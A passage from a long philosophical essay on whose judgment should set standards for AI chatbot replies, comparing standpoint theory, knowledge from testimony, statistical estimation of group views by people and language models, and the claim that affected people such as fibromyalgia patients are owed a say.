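The theorem also works in reverse. If each of 101 voters has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. This is one way to understand Milanovich's main objection, that disadvantaged people can absorb the same false ideas as everyone else. Milanovich cites the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's example of a woman in rural India who believes, as her community does, that a husband's violence is a natural part of marriage. A vote in that community would confirm the belief. Similarly, some people with fibromyalgia may prefer a reply with advice to try harder if doctors and relatives have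 spent years telling them they are lazy.

Milanovich answers Bright's worry by saying that a standpoint is always open to revision and has failed if it does not fit the experience of the group's members. This helps, but someone still has to judge when it has failed. Toole and other defenders of the theory leave open how to identify who has achieved a standpoint. A company that wants overseers with lived experience can therefore check that they have a diagnosis, but it has no accepted way to check that they have a standpoint. Taking a vote among patients is much easier, which is an advantage of Bright's proposal.

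### Psychiatric service users

Some of the best-documented examples of a critical standpoint come from people who have received psychiatric treatment, who often call themselves service users or survivors. Judi Chamberlin, who helped found a patients' liberation group in Boston, wrote in 1978 that many former patients still believed they had deserved what happened to them in hospital. They gained confidence by comparing experiences they had never discussed before, and began to ask what a good place for someone in distress would be like. As the theory predicts, the treatment alone had not given them this critical view.

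Service users challenged several assumptions in psychiatry. Researchers tended to judge a treatment by whether it reduced symptoms. Many service users replied that a person with fewer symptoms may still have severe side effects, no friends and no meaningful occupation. Researchers have since studied these outcomes more often. The Hearing Voices Network, which grew out of service users' own experiences, looks at the role of trauma in hearing voices and helps people live with their voices. It has influenced academic research on the subject.

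In the early 2000s, a team that included Diana Rose, a researcher who had used psychiatric services herself, reviewed the evidence on electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass an electric current through the brain to treat severe depression and other conditions. The team included interviews and reports from outside the scientific journals, which earlier reviewers had left out. It found that fewer patients felt they had benefited than those reviewers had reported, and that memory loss and doubts about consent were central concerns.

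Anyone could have included the interviews, so the review does not show that only service users could have reached these findings. It does suggest they had a reason to look where others had not, much as Jane did. The examples are also successes picked by supporters of the theory. Nobody has counted how often service users proposed ideas that turned out to be wrong, or how often psychiatrists without such experience corrected their own field. Service users do not all agree, either, and many are grateful for the treatment they received.

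Projects that involve service users face a dilemma about whom to recruit. Professionals often doubt the credibility of participants who know little about research, but complain that those who know a lot are no longer typical patients. Standpoint theorists can answer that they never wanted a typical patient. Rose, for example, describes a service user researcher as someone who uses the experience of treatment throughout the research, rather than a researcher who happens to have been a patient. A company choosing people to write rubrics for conversations about mental health would face the same dilemma. One typical patient can report her own reaction to a reply, and a survey of many can show which reactions are common. But someone with a standpoint may notice that the rubric rewards attention to symptoms and ignores the rest of a person's life.

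### Whether outsiders can come to know

Some people conclude from standpoint theory that outsiders can never properly understand an oppression they have not experienced. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues against this. Standpoint theorists seldom state the conclusion outright, but Tilton shows that it follows from two claims that many of them make or suggest:

1. Only people in a disadvantaged position can achieve the standpoint that goes with it.
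2. People without that standpoint face strict limits on what they can know about important matters.
3. So people in dominant positions face such limits.

Theorists differ most over the claim that only disadvantaged people can achieve the standpoint:

| Theorist | What the standpoint comes from | Can outsiders achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hartsock | The material conditions of women's lives, and political struggle | Her writing suggests not |
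| Collins | Experiences that Black women share | No, though she later denied that only Black women can produce Black feminist thought |
| Harding | Inquiry that starts from the lives of disadvantaged people | Yes |
| Wylie | Critical awareness of how power affects what people know | She does not discuss it |
| Toole, in 2023 | Consciousness-raising | Yes |

Tilton rejects the first premise and supports this by comparing two white feminists of the 1970s. Susan Brownmiller did important work on rape but repeated the myth that Black men are especially likely to commit it. Gerda Lerner had criticised that myth three years earlier, in 1972, and explained how it also harmed Black women. Brownmiller's race helps explain her mistake but cannot have made it inevitable, since Lerner was also white.

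Tilton also thinks that the belief in unavoidable ignorance does harm, because it gives people in dominant positions an excuse not to learn and leaves all the work of explaining an injustice to those who suffer it. A company could use the same excuse to avoid studying how its chatbot treats disabled people, by saying that its staff cannot understand disability.

Standpoint theorists who disagree can reply that outsiders can learn to see a problem, but usually after someone with the experience has seen it first. Lerner herself wrote that Black women had seen the connection clearly and had been among the first to fight lynching. Tilton largely accepts this reply. Disadvantaged people have evidence that the social order is not natural, notice a mismatch between stereotypes and their own lives, and gain if things change. According to Tilton, these advantages are crucial when a group first develops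 a standpoint, but individuals who join later can manage without them. If that is right, a team of well-read outsiders could judge familiar problems well and still be slow to notice new ones.

Another reply is that some knowledge cannot be passed on in words. The philosopher Quill Kukla mentions how easily city dwellers move through a crowd, and what disabled people know about a building from using it. Tilton agrees that such knowledge exists, but does not call it a standpoint, because people acquire it without any critical work. Whether an overseer needs this knowledge, whatever it is called, depends on whether having it changes the overseer's judgments. A later section describes research that has measured such differences between raters.

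Tilton does not think learning is easy for outsiders. Mariana Ortega, another philosopher, describes white feminists who read and cite women of colour, sincerely want to understand them, and still get them wrong. She calls this "loving, knowing ignorance". Reading alone does not fix it, because nobody is there to correct the reader's misunderstandings. Tilton therefore recommends talking to people who have had the experience and can correct the outsider. Whether outsiders should also defer to these people is a separate question, which belongs to the view that those affected are owed a say.

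### Whether a language model could have a standpoint

A language model resembles Ortega's well-read outsider because it was trained on much of what feminists, disabled people and service users have written, including their concepts and their criticisms of experts. If Tilton and Toole are right that outsiders can achieve a standpoint, the model's lack of experience does not by itself prevent it from achieving one. A model asked for ten explanations of why so few women take the logic class would probably include Jane's, because many women have written about avoiding harassment.

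But a human outsider also has a social position. Lerner could ask how being white affected what she noticed. Milanovich requires this of anyone who develops a standpoint, because doing so involves understanding one's own position in relation to others. A language model earns no wages, applies for no benefits and does not fall ill. It gains nothing if doctors start to believe women in pain. Developers can reward it for pointing out unfair treatment, but they choose what to reward and may leave out criticism of their own company.

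Collins observed that Black domestic workers in the United States knew many secrets of the white families who employed them, because their work took them into every part of the house and the families did not think them important enough to hide things from. Wylie illustrates this with the detective novel *Blanche on the Lam*, in which a domestic worker learns of her employers' murderous secrets because they hardly notice her. In *Digital Dirty Laundry*, Cotton (2026) argues that chatbots do have a similarly unusual social position in one respect, since people speak unguardedly to them because they consider them socially unimportant. Studies since the 1990s have found that people are more willing to tell a machine than a person about drug use, crime, unsafe sex and thoughts of suicide. The woman with fibromyalgia might tell a chatbot that she lies to her doctor about exercising.

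Developers also train later models on conversations with users. A model may therefore learn from things that users have never told a doctor, which would give it different evidence, one of the advantages that standpoint theorists describe. Cotton warns that this evidence covers only some people, who may report their own lives inaccurately.

Cotton nevertheless denies that chatbots have a standpoint. Blanche understands why the family ignores her, and can draw conclusions from this and act on them. According to Cotton, a chatbot is not aware of its place in society, and cannot experience exclusion or resist it. Cotton adds that chatbots match statistical patterns and do not reflect or revise their beliefs. This last point is the weakest, since current models work through long problems, find their own mistakes and change their answers. They can also describe their role in society when asked.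 Cotton's stronger point is that a chatbot has no exclusion of its own to make sense of. If models turned out to have interests that people could harm, that point would need reconsidering.

Access to secrets does not make anyone critical, either. Cotton asked ChatGPT to complete a sentence about what a person with a certain name likes to do. In the completions, Manuel liked cooking spicy food, Mikael liked building tiny robots and Misaki liked watching moonlight on water. These are only three examples, but they illustrate how a model can pick up stereotypes from the same writing that contains people's private thoughts. A standpoint is supposed to help people question those stereotypes.

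The benefits also go to someone else. Blanche could use what she learned to protect herself, but chatbot companies, as Cotton points out, hold the conversations and decide who may study them. If thousands of patients have told a chatbot that exercise made them worse, the company can discover this and decide whether to change its rubric. The patients cannot see the pattern unless they compare experiences, as Chamberlin's groups did.

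## The view that testimony and estimation can replace experience

Supporters of the third view think an overseer can learn about an experience by talking with people who have had it, much as the former patients in Chamberlin's groups learned about each other's treatment. If the woman with fibromyalgia explains what six years of pain have been like, an overseer who has never had the illness can consider her account when ranking the two replies. Some supporters are philosophers who study how much a person can learn about an experience from someone else's testimony. Others are computer scientists who study how accurately a person or a model can estimate a group's judgments.

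### What people can learn from testimony

In *Knowing What It Is Like*, Yuri Cath tries to resolve the tension between two plausible ideas. The first, which Cath calls the experience condition, is that only someone who has had an experience knows what it is like. The second, which Cath calls the answer condition, is that knowing what an experience is like requires knowing an answer to the question "What is it like?"

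The two conditions are compatible, but they suggest different views of how this knowledge spreads. A veteran should be able to pass on what war is like by talking if knowing it means only knowing the answer to a question, but not if it also requires having been to war. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, uses the example of Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran who wrote a book to explain what going to war was like, both for young people who might enlist and for politicians who might send them to fight. If the experience condition is strictly true, readers who have never been to war cannot learn what he hoped to teach them.

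Cath resolves the tension by asking why people care who knows what. In one example, James has learned that a bookshop is on Flinders Street in Melbourne, but he doesn't know the city and couldn't find the shop. Anyone lost with him would say he doesn't know where it is, even though he can name the street. Similarly, a head chef going on holiday needs a replacement who can recognise a dish with too much salt and imagine how another ingredient would change it, which a cook who had only read about saltiness could not do. Cath thinks that when people say someone knows what an experience is like, they usually mean the person has abilities of this kind, much like the ones Lewis listed. Having the experience is normally the best way to acquire these abilities, so people tend to assume it is the only way.

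A company choosing an overseer is in the chef's position. It needs someone who will judge replies reliably, and it has less reason to care how that person learned to.

People can have these abilities to a greater or lesser degree, so knowledge of what something is like comes in degrees too. Cath distinguishes three grades:

- Gold knowledge comes from the experience itself. Marlantes has gold knowledge of war.
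- Silver knowledge comes from a different but similar experience. An ambulance officer who has treated traumatised, badly injured and sometimes violent people can read about combat, notice what it has in common with her work, and use her own memories to imagine it.
- Bronze knowledge does not draw on any relevant experience. A person can learn from books and interviews how soldiers feel in combat without connecting this to anything in their own life.

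Testimony alone provides only bronze knowledge, but it can help someone reach silver by showing them which of their own memories are relevant. Bronze knowledge can be more or less complete. A person who has studied only soldiers' guilt and shame knows less than one who has also studied their camaraderie and elation. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans, and Cath thinks it perfectly reasonable to say that she knows what war is like better than he does.

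Silver knowledge may not be possible for every experience. War and parenthood have many parts, and an outsider may have experienced some of them. A very simple experience, such as seeing red, may have no parts that a person could know from other experiences.

The grades are only a rough guide to how well someone can imagine an experience. A person with severe aphantasia, who has little or no visual imagination, may have visited a room many times and still picture it less well than someone who has only seen a photograph. Someone who tasted Vegemite twice, years ago, may no longer be able to tell it from Marmite. A company that recruits raters with fibromyalgia can therefore expect them to imagine the illness better than most people, though some may not. Cath also suggests a platinum grade for what a person knows while having the experience.

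### Silver knowledge for people, bronze for AI evaluators

A human overseer who has never had fibromyalgia may still have silver knowledge of it. She may remember a month of back pain, the exhaustion of flu, and an employer who did not believe she was ill, and she can use the patient's account to combine these memories into a partial picture of the illness. An AI evaluator, assuming it feels nothing, seems limited to bronze knowledge, because it has no memories of pain and can only connect one description of pain with another.

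An AI evaluator may still have extensive bronze knowledge. A model has processed far more accounts of chronic pain than any doctor could read, and it may have learned from them that some patients spend days in bed after exercise. A healthy rater with silver knowledge may never have heard this. Such facts affect which reply is better, so an evaluator with a great deal of bronze knowledge could rank the replies better than a person with a little silver knowledge.

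Judging how bad an experience is may be a different matter. In reply to Paul's argument about parenthood, Cath suggests that a childless woman might be able to roughly estimate how good or bad parenthood would be for her if she has had similar experiences, which could include babysitting or looking after younger siblings. This reply depends on silver knowledge, because she already knows how good or bad those experiences felt, so it does not help an AI evaluator that has had no such experiences.

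Faulkner (2021) argues in *Communicating your point of view* that bronze knowledge is not knowledge of what an experience is like. A listener can treat a statement as evidence, just as a doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles. She may then know that the statement is true, but this is knowledge of an ordinary fact. Faulkner contrasts this with a physicist who tells someone that E = mc². The physicist could also explain the reasons, and a listener who followed them would know the formula at first hand. A person in pain cannot share her grounds for saying what the pain is like in this way, because they are visible only from her own point of view. When she puts them into words, her description leaves that point of view out.

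Faulkner is more optimistic about imagination. He thinks that a listener who imagines the speaker's point of view well enough can learn what the speaker knows, and that this knowledge is no worse than the speaker's own. If so, a company should look for raters who are good at imagining other people's lives, as well as raters who have been ill. An AI evaluator that cannot imagine pain would not know what pain is like. But Faulkner accepts that people can learn from testimony that what a speaker says is true, so he and Cath disagree about whether such information counts as knowing what pain is like, not about whether an evaluator could have it. On either view, an evaluator could find the right ranking if it depends only on facts that patients can state.

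### Mistakes about other people's experiences

At the end of *Knowing What It Is Like*, Cath discusses mistakes people can make when they try to understand experiences they have not had, such as being arrogant about how much they can learn. At a 2017 Australian fundraising event where chief executives slept outdoors for a night, some of them put on virtual-reality headsets that simulated homelessness. Critics called this tone deaf and pointed out that, unlike homeless people, the executives knew they could stop at any time. Cath agrees that nobody can gain a homeless person's experience from a headset. But people can try to learn something about another person's life without believing they know what it is like to live it, and some people, such as the partner of a disabled person, have a duty to try.

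A person may also have no experience that is similar enough to help. Paul's example is a blind saxophonist who could gain sight through surgery but cannot imagine what seeing would be like. Cath accepts that this is true of someone who lacks a whole sense, but thinks most experiences people want to understand have parts they already know. An AI evaluator without any sensations would be worse off than the saxophonist, who can at least hear and touch.

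Two people can also react differently to the same event. Marama has been caving and may assume that Bill feels much as she does underground, but Bill is claustrophobic. Cath takes a more serious example from the philosopher Helen Ngo, in which a white person tries a simulation of everyday racism. She may conclude that the incidents are not that bad, because they do not mean to her what they mean to someone who has lived with racism. Silver knowledge can mislead an overseer in the same way. If exercise cured her back pain, she may think the woman with fibromyalgia is making an excuse. An AI evaluator has no back pain to generalise from, but it could learn the same assumption from what people have written about theirs.

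Familiar experiences can also combine in unfamiliar ways. Cath has a good idea of what it would be like to eat kiwifruit while walking down Sydney Road, because he has done each separately, but little idea of what the walk would be like on psychedelic drugs, which he has never taken. Someone who has had pain, bad sleep and self-doubt at different times may not know what it is like to have them together for six years. Cath thinks testimony can warn people about errors like these. An AI evaluator would get such warnings about its own verdicts only if its developers arranged for patients to check them.

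### Estimating what a group would say

An overseer may not need to know what pain is like if the task is to predict what people in pain would say about a reply. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats such prediction as a statistical problem. It distinguishes direct rating, in which members of a group give their own judgments of a text, from perspective-taking, in which a group member, an outsider or a model estimates how the group would judge it.

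For a text x and a group g, the target is the group's average judgment:

f*(x, g) = average of Y(x) over all members of g

Y(x) is one group member's judgment. If it is 1 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic", the average is the share of the group that finds the text toxic. For the two replies, the average could be the share of people with fibromyalgia who prefer Reply A. A woman with fibromyalgia knows which reply she prefers, but she has to estimate this share just as an outsider does.

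Amin and colleagues measure the error of an estimate by squaring its distance from the true average. If k people, or k runs of a model, each make an estimate and someone averages the results, the expected error is:

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

- μ is the bias, meaning how far the estimates are too high or too low on average.
- V is the variance, which measures how widely single estimates scatter.
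- γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimators. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all err together.

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. The bias and the middle term (the correlation floor) stay the same however many people take part. The correlation floor remains because people from the same culture tend to make the same mistakes, as do models trained on the same data.

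People who estimate another group's views can make two mistakes that reinforce each other. Amin and colleagues imagine an older person estimating how Generation Z would judge the slang word "slay". She may think only of the few young people she knows, who are not typical, and she may also hear the word as violent. If each mistake raises her estimate of the share who would object by 0.1, her total bias is 0.2 and her squared error is 0.04. If the two mistakes occurred separately, their squared errors would add up to only 0.02. The researchers think a model's mistakes are less likely to reinforce each other, since some come from gaps in the text it first learned from and others from its later training as an assistant. They call their evidence for this explanation soft.

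### How many raters it takes to beat a model

Suppose 40% of a group would call a comment toxic and 60% would not. One member, picked at random, answers 1 for toxic or 0 for not toxic. As an estimate of the group's average, her answer has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. She may be right about her own opinion, but it is a poor guide to what the group thinks. If several randomly picked members answer independently, the expected squared error of their average is 0.24 divided by the number who answer.

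Suppose a model's estimates average 60%, so its bias is 0.2, and their variance is 0.01. A single estimate has an error of 0.2² + 0.01 = 0.05. For a worse model, with a bias of 0.4 and the same variance, the error is 0.4² + 0.01 = 0.17.

| Members who rate the comment | Error of their average | Compared with a model with bias 0.2 (error 0.05) | Compared with a model with bias 0.4 (error 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
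| 1 | 0.24 | Model is better | Model is better |
| 2 | 0.12 | Model is better | Members are better |
| 4 | 0.06 | Model is better | Members are better |
| 5 | 0.048 | Members are better | Members are better |

Running the better model many times would reduce its error only a little, because its bias alone contributes 0.04. Seven members, with an error of about 0.034, would be more accurate however often the model ran. Fewer members are enough when the group largely agrees. If 90% would give the same answer, a single rating has an error of 0.09, and two members (0.045) are more accurate than a model with an error of 0.05. A model is therefore most useful when the group is divided and the developers can afford only a few raters.

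### How models compared with people

Amin and colleagues tested their argument on 120 online comments from an earlier study. At least 50 women and at least 50 men had rated each comment directly. For each group, the researchers treated the share who called a comment toxic or very toxic as the true average. They also recruited non-binary people, but got only about 15 direct ratings per comment from them. If opinion splits 40/60, an average of 15 ratings is typically off by about 0.13, so the "true" figures for this group are uncertain.

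Other people and models from several companies then estimated what percentage of each group would call a comment toxic, without access to the direct ratings. The researchers asked the models for a percentage instead of using persona prompting, which would have meant telling them to answer as a woman or a man.

For all three groups, a single estimate by a GPT model had a lower error than a single person's estimate. For women's judgments, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings by women, and many projects collect no more than that. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) recommended five ratings per comment as the best balance between cost and accuracy, but warned that no single label fits every demographic group. Whether a model's estimate was better than a person's depended on the model.

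People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would find a comment toxic. Averaging several people's estimates helped, but adding more estimates soon made little difference. People were also less accurate about a gender other than their own, especially when women estimated men's judgments. The model's accuracy varied less from group to group. Running one model repeatedly helped little because it gave nearly the same answer each time. Combining models from different families helped modestly.

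A model's estimates may be consistent but wrong. Amin and colleagues compared raw models with versions further trained as assistants. For one mid-sized Gemma model, this training cut the variance of its estimates to about a thirtieth but increased its average bias from 0.009 to 0.098. The assistant versions still made smaller errors overall when the researchers used a single estimate. Averaging many estimates would remove the raw model's variance, but not the assistant's bias.

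### When reasoning makes estimates worse

In Amin and colleagues' tests, having models write out their reasoning before answering did not reliably improve their estimates and sometimes made them much worse. One comment contained the words "MEN ARE TRASH". The model Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment was not aimed at non-binary people and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, but 89% did. The model had applied a definition of toxicity to the comment instead of estimating how many people would call it toxic, an error the researchers call criterion drift.

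Reasoning tended to lower the estimates in the cases the researchers examined. Non-binary raters called comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Qwen3 8B's initial estimate was too high, at 79%, so reasoning made it more accurate. The initial estimates from Qwen3 32B and a small GPT model were slightly too low, at 61% and 59%, and reasoning made them less accurate.

An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake about the two replies. If developers ask how many patients would prefer Reply B, the evaluator may reason that every treatment on the list is medically sound and give a high figure. But patients who have heard the same advice for years may not prefer it. Amin and colleagues call their reading of the models' reasoning preliminary and expect that newer models may behave differently. Developers can check this by comparing estimates made with and without reasoning against real patients'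 ratings.

### Groups that models estimate less well

To study narrower groups, Amin and colleagues used DICES-350, a collection of chatbot conversations with more than 100 direct safety ratings each. All 16 models they tested became less accurate as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. Errors also tended to be larger for less common groups, such as Black raters compared with White raters. But several models estimated the judgments of Generation Z men with no more than a high-school education better than those of Generation Z as a whole, perhaps because their training data included plenty of text by or about such men. DICES-350 contains no human estimates of these groups' judgments, so the results do not show whether people would have done better.

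A model's estimates can also have a low average error without capturing how two groups differ. Suppose men and non-binary people differ by a few percentage points on most comments, in either direction. A model that gives the same figure for both groups can be close for both but will miss every difference. Amin and colleagues therefore checked whether the estimated differences between groups on each comment matched the real ones.

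When men and non-binary people each estimated their own group's judgments, the differences between their estimates had a correlation of 0.312 with the real differences between the groups. Several models had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.08, and only GPT-5.1, with low or moderate reasoning, did about as well as the people. Yet models had a lower overall error than people when estimating non-binary people's judgments. They estimated fairly accurately how often this group found comments toxic, but most could not identify which comments it would judge differently from men. The size of the human advantage is uncertain because a correlation of 0.312 is not high and few non-binary people took part.

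Sharing a gender did not clearly help people estimate the views of women or men. People who estimated the views of another gender scored 0.353, and those who estimated the views of their own scored 0.265, with widely overlapping margins of error. The best models scored about the same.

These results concern toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, and may not carry over to patients' judgments of medical advice. People with fibromyalgia are a much narrower group than women or men, which suggests that models would be less accurate about them, but they have also written a great deal about their illness. Researchers could test this by asking enough people with fibromyalgia to rate the replies.

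Even a perfect estimate of the average can be wrong about one person. If 60% of people with fibromyalgia prefer Reply A, an evaluator that always chooses Reply A will choose wrongly for the other 40%. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares models' ratings with those of individual people. People wrote an opinion on a question and then rated summaries of public opinion on qualities such as representativeness. Models received the same opinions and rated the same summaries under the same instructions. The correlation between the models' ratings and the people's never exceeded 0.4, although larger models did better than small ones.

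### Someone has to judge first

The main objection to replacing experience with estimation is that estimates of what a group would say depend on judgments its members have already made. Amin and colleagues could tell that 42% was a bad estimate only because non-binary people had rated the comment themselves. The models' good estimates also depend on what members of these groups have written. If a model correctly predicts that patients will dislike Reply B, it can do so because earlier patients received similar advice and wrote about how they felt.

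Supporters can answer that the overseer still does not need the experience. A few hundred patients could judge a sample of replies, and a model could extend their judgments to a million more. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, developed a method that could help. In one of their illustrations, the true share is 40% but a model's simulated respondents average 60%, the same bias of 0.2 as in the example above. With six or fewer simulated answers, the margin of error is too wide to be useful. With eighteen or more, the wrong figure looks precise because the margin is too narrow to include the true share.

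Huang and colleagues choose the number of simulated answers by trying the model on similar questions that real people have already answered. They use the largest number at which the margin of error still includes the real result often enough. This number also indicates how many real respondents the model is equivalent to on questions of that kind. The method therefore reduces the number of people a survey needs, but it still requires real people's answers to similar questions.

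Estimation also works only if the new question resembles the old ones. Patients' ratings of advice about exercise may be a good guide to how they would rate similar advice, but they are a poorer guide to what patients would think of a new drug, or of a chatbot that contacts them every morning to ask about their pain. Nobody has lived with these things yet, so there are no experienced patients whose opinions a model could estimate. Amin and colleagues recommend that people check models' estimates regularly, because a model can settle on a figure that is stable but wrong. Patients would have to do this checking when the estimates are of patients' opinions.

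## The view that those affected are owed a say

Some people think patients are owed a say in what counts as good advice from a chatbot because they have to live with that advice, even if they judge it no better than a doctor or an AI evaluator would. Suppose a model could predict perfectly how people with fibromyalgia would judge any reply, and a company trained its chatbot on those predictions without ever asking a patient anything. On this view, the company would still be doing something wrong, because the patients had no part in deciding what good advice is.

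Democratic elections rest on a similar idea. An economist probably knows more than a bus driver about the effects of a new tax, but each has one vote. A pollster with perfect forecasts could not replace an election, because a forecast only describes which government voters would choose, without letting them choose it.

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever sets the standards for an AI system makes trade-offs that evidence alone cannot settle, such as how much reassurance to give up for a more complete answer.
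2. Some people bear the consequences of these trade-offs and cannot easily avoid them.
3. People in that position should have a part in the decision, whether or not they judge better than others.
4. So they should have a part in setting the standards.

In *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, Fontes and Jansen (2025) make a point similar to the first premise. They think that AI systems for managing a city draw on particular values and reproduce them, and that public participation lets residents discuss those values and the trade-offs between them. The third premise is the controversial one, and people defend it on grounds of fairness, accountability and trust.

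### Fairness, accountability and trust

The argument from fairness is that nobody should impose risks on other people without consulting them. If a company has its chatbot recommend exercise to everyone in chronic pain, the company saves money by using a simple rule, while some patients spend the next two days in bed. The unfairness is greater when people cannot leave. A patient can try another chatbot, but someone who needs welfare benefits cannot apply to another city's welfare office. The argument does not settle who counts as affected or how to weigh their interests. Taxpayers also have a stake in welfare, though a smaller one than a family waiting for a payment.

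Accountability means people with power over others have to explain how they use it, and face consequences if the explanation is poor. An AI evaluator can explain its score, but nobody can sue it or vote it out of office, so a person or organisation has to answer for it. Patients who help set the standards learn what the company is doing and can demand reasons. Courts, regulators and elected councillors can demand reasons too, so accountability is a reason to give affected people a say mainly where nobody else is likely to ask on their behalf.

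The argument from trust is about results. Elissa Redmiles, who studies algorithmic fairness at Georgetown University, said such systems "only work when people buy into them", in an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit. But taking part may not in fact make people more trusting, and trust can be misplaced. A company could hold friendly workshops, change nothing, and end up with users who trust a bad chatbot but still have a complaint on grounds of fairness.

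### How a say differs from knowledge

Standpoint theorists and defenders of the experience view both base their case on what people know. The people with a claim to a say may not be the ones with that knowledge. A nurse who recovered from fibromyalgia ten years ago knows a lot about the illness, but has little claim to a say over a chatbot she will never use. A man diagnosed yesterday has such a claim, though he has almost no experience of the illness.

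Cities have set up advisory bodies made up of experts and others that include the people affected. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, which advises the city on algorithms, consists of academic experts. Amsterdam had a Participation Council that included people who received benefits. Someone who wanted only the best-informed advice about an algorithm might prefer the academics, but the people receiving benefits are the ones who could be investigated if it made a mistake.

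Patients who have a say can still be wrong about which reply helps, as any majority of raters can. Writing a rubric also differs from refusing an operation, because a patient who refuses risks her own body, while a panel that writes a rubric risks the bodies of thousands of strangers. Respect for individual choice therefore supports letting each user tell the chatbot what sort of help she wants, but it does not by itself give five patients authority over all the others. A panel needs some further reason to count as speaking for them.

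### Who can speak for the people affected

People in meetings often settle this informally, by deferring to whoever in the room shares an identity with the people under discussion. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticised this deference in a 2020 essay, *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, and Flanigan (2022) quotes several of his points in *Credibility and the Standpoint Expectation*. The educated and well connected are more likely to reach positions of influence, so the one disabled person at a technology company's meeting may have little in common with most disabled people. Suffering also does not necessarily teach people what to do about its causes; as Táíwò writes, "oppression is not a prep school". He adds that deferring protects people from criticism and from any real engagement with the other person's struggles.

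The best reply is that people can have a say without others deferring to them. A city could ask benefit recipients to elect representatives, or draw names by lot from its list of recipients. Those people would speak for the others because of how the city chose them, and colleagues could argue with them as with any other representative. This does not fully solve the problem, because people who are very ill or work two jobs are more likely to decline the invitation. But the organisers can see who declined and try to reach them, which they cannot do if they defer to whoever is already present.

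Flanigan criticizes what she calls the standpoint expectation, the practice of having speakers disclose their experience of oppression or privilege so that listeners can decide how much to believe them. She accepts that a retail worker is a good source on what it is like to earn the minimum wage, but that experience does not qualify the worker to say whether raising the minimum wage will cause unemployment. Listeners easily confuse these two kinds of knowledge, and they may also assume that all retail workers agree with the one who is speaking.

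Listeners cannot check much of what they need to know. Flanigan imagines a mother who would rather stay at home with her children than have the government subsidise daycare. A standpoint theorist might suspect that social pressure had shaped this preference, but a listener cannot tell whether it did. Rewarding hardship with credibility also encourages exaggeration. The rapper Notorious B.I.G. described a childhood without Christmas, but his mother later told a reporter that he had never missed one. The practice also burdens honest speakers, because a survivor of sexual violence may have to disclose it before anyone will listen to her on the subject.

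Much of this is convincing as a criticism of using identity to measure credibility. It has less force against a claim to a say, because the retail worker can ask for a part in setting the minimum wage without claiming to know how it will affect employment. Flanigan herself mentions moral reasons for including previously excluded groups. She also points out that judges often dismiss victims of violence from juries in assault and murder trials, because their experience may distort how they weigh the evidence. But jurors decide someone else's case, and people who will live under an AI system are more like the parties to a trial, who have a right to speak although nobody expects them to be impartial. An organiser who invites people from a list of those affected can also let them contribute anonymously, as Flanigan recommends, so that nobody has to recount a trauma to be heard.

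### Which complaints count inside AI companies

Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 developers, researchers, activists and other technologists between 2021 and 2023 and asked how they raised ethical concerns. He found that colleagues took a concern more seriously when it came with numbers, automated tests or citations. One engineer was unhappy with his company's model cards (short documents describing an AI model's uses and limits) because another person might answer the cards' questions differently. His team was building software to fill in the cards automatically.

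Concerns based on personal experience fared worse. A developer of virtual-reality software, the only woman of colour on her team, asked for hands in different skin colours and for controls that a person with one hand could use. She first cited research suggesting that inclusive products bring customers back. When that failed, she told colleagues how it felt to look down and see white hands instead of her own. The team made the hands grey but did not build the features she had asked for because, as she recalled the explanation, "nobody asked for it".

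She had asked for it, so "nobody" presumably meant no paying customer. A company that counts only customers' requests will not hear from people the product has already put off. Her complaint included both knowledge of how the white hands felt to a user with darker skin and a claim that people like her should count when the team decides what to build. Widder found many of his participants through other participants, and 57 of the 75 were men, so his examples show how companies can dismiss such complaints but not how often they do. He wants companies to keep measuring, but with "humble technical practices", meaning methods that state openly what they cannot capture. A developer could apply this to an AI evaluator by publishing its empathy scores with a note that no patient had rated the replies.

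Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, want evaluations to include "experiential experts", people who are living an experience or are close to someone who is, as well as experts with professional training. Their work in Togo shows what such people can add. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who would receive cash payments. Privacy specialists worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could identify people from the records. Villagers worried that their spouses or neighbours would find out private things about them. The researchers had first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and got blank stares. The villagers had much more to say when asked how they would feel if a husband or wife saw the data.

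Kahn and Kohli argue for consulting people because of what they know, which they distinguish from inviting people because they have a stake. In their analogy, engineers should judge whether an aeroplane's structure is sound and passengers should judge whether the seats are comfortable. This is a sensible way to divide up expertise, but passengers also have a stake in the structure, since they die if a wing breaks. They should not design the wing, but they could reasonably want a say in how much extra risk an airline may accept to save fuel. Kahn and Kohli leave open who should decide which harms matter most, and what to do when experts of different kinds disagree.

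*Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) presents LEAF, a framework that sets out where lived experience could enter the development of an AI system.

| Stage | What people with lived experience would do |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Help to decide what needs solving, for example in design workshops |
| Collecting and labelling data | Point out who is missing, and label text about their own communities |
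| Designing the model | Help to define goals such as fairness for the setting |
| Evaluation | Test the system in realistic situations and judge its outputs |
| After release | Report harms through diaries, interviews or community reporting tools |

Gautam and colleagues also want governments to require participation, which would make it less dependent on a company's goodwill. However, none of the framework's stages includes a vote or a veto, so a developer could follow it, hear that people do not want the system, and release it anyway. Under jury learning, a method described in a later section, developers still choose whose judgments a model should follow.

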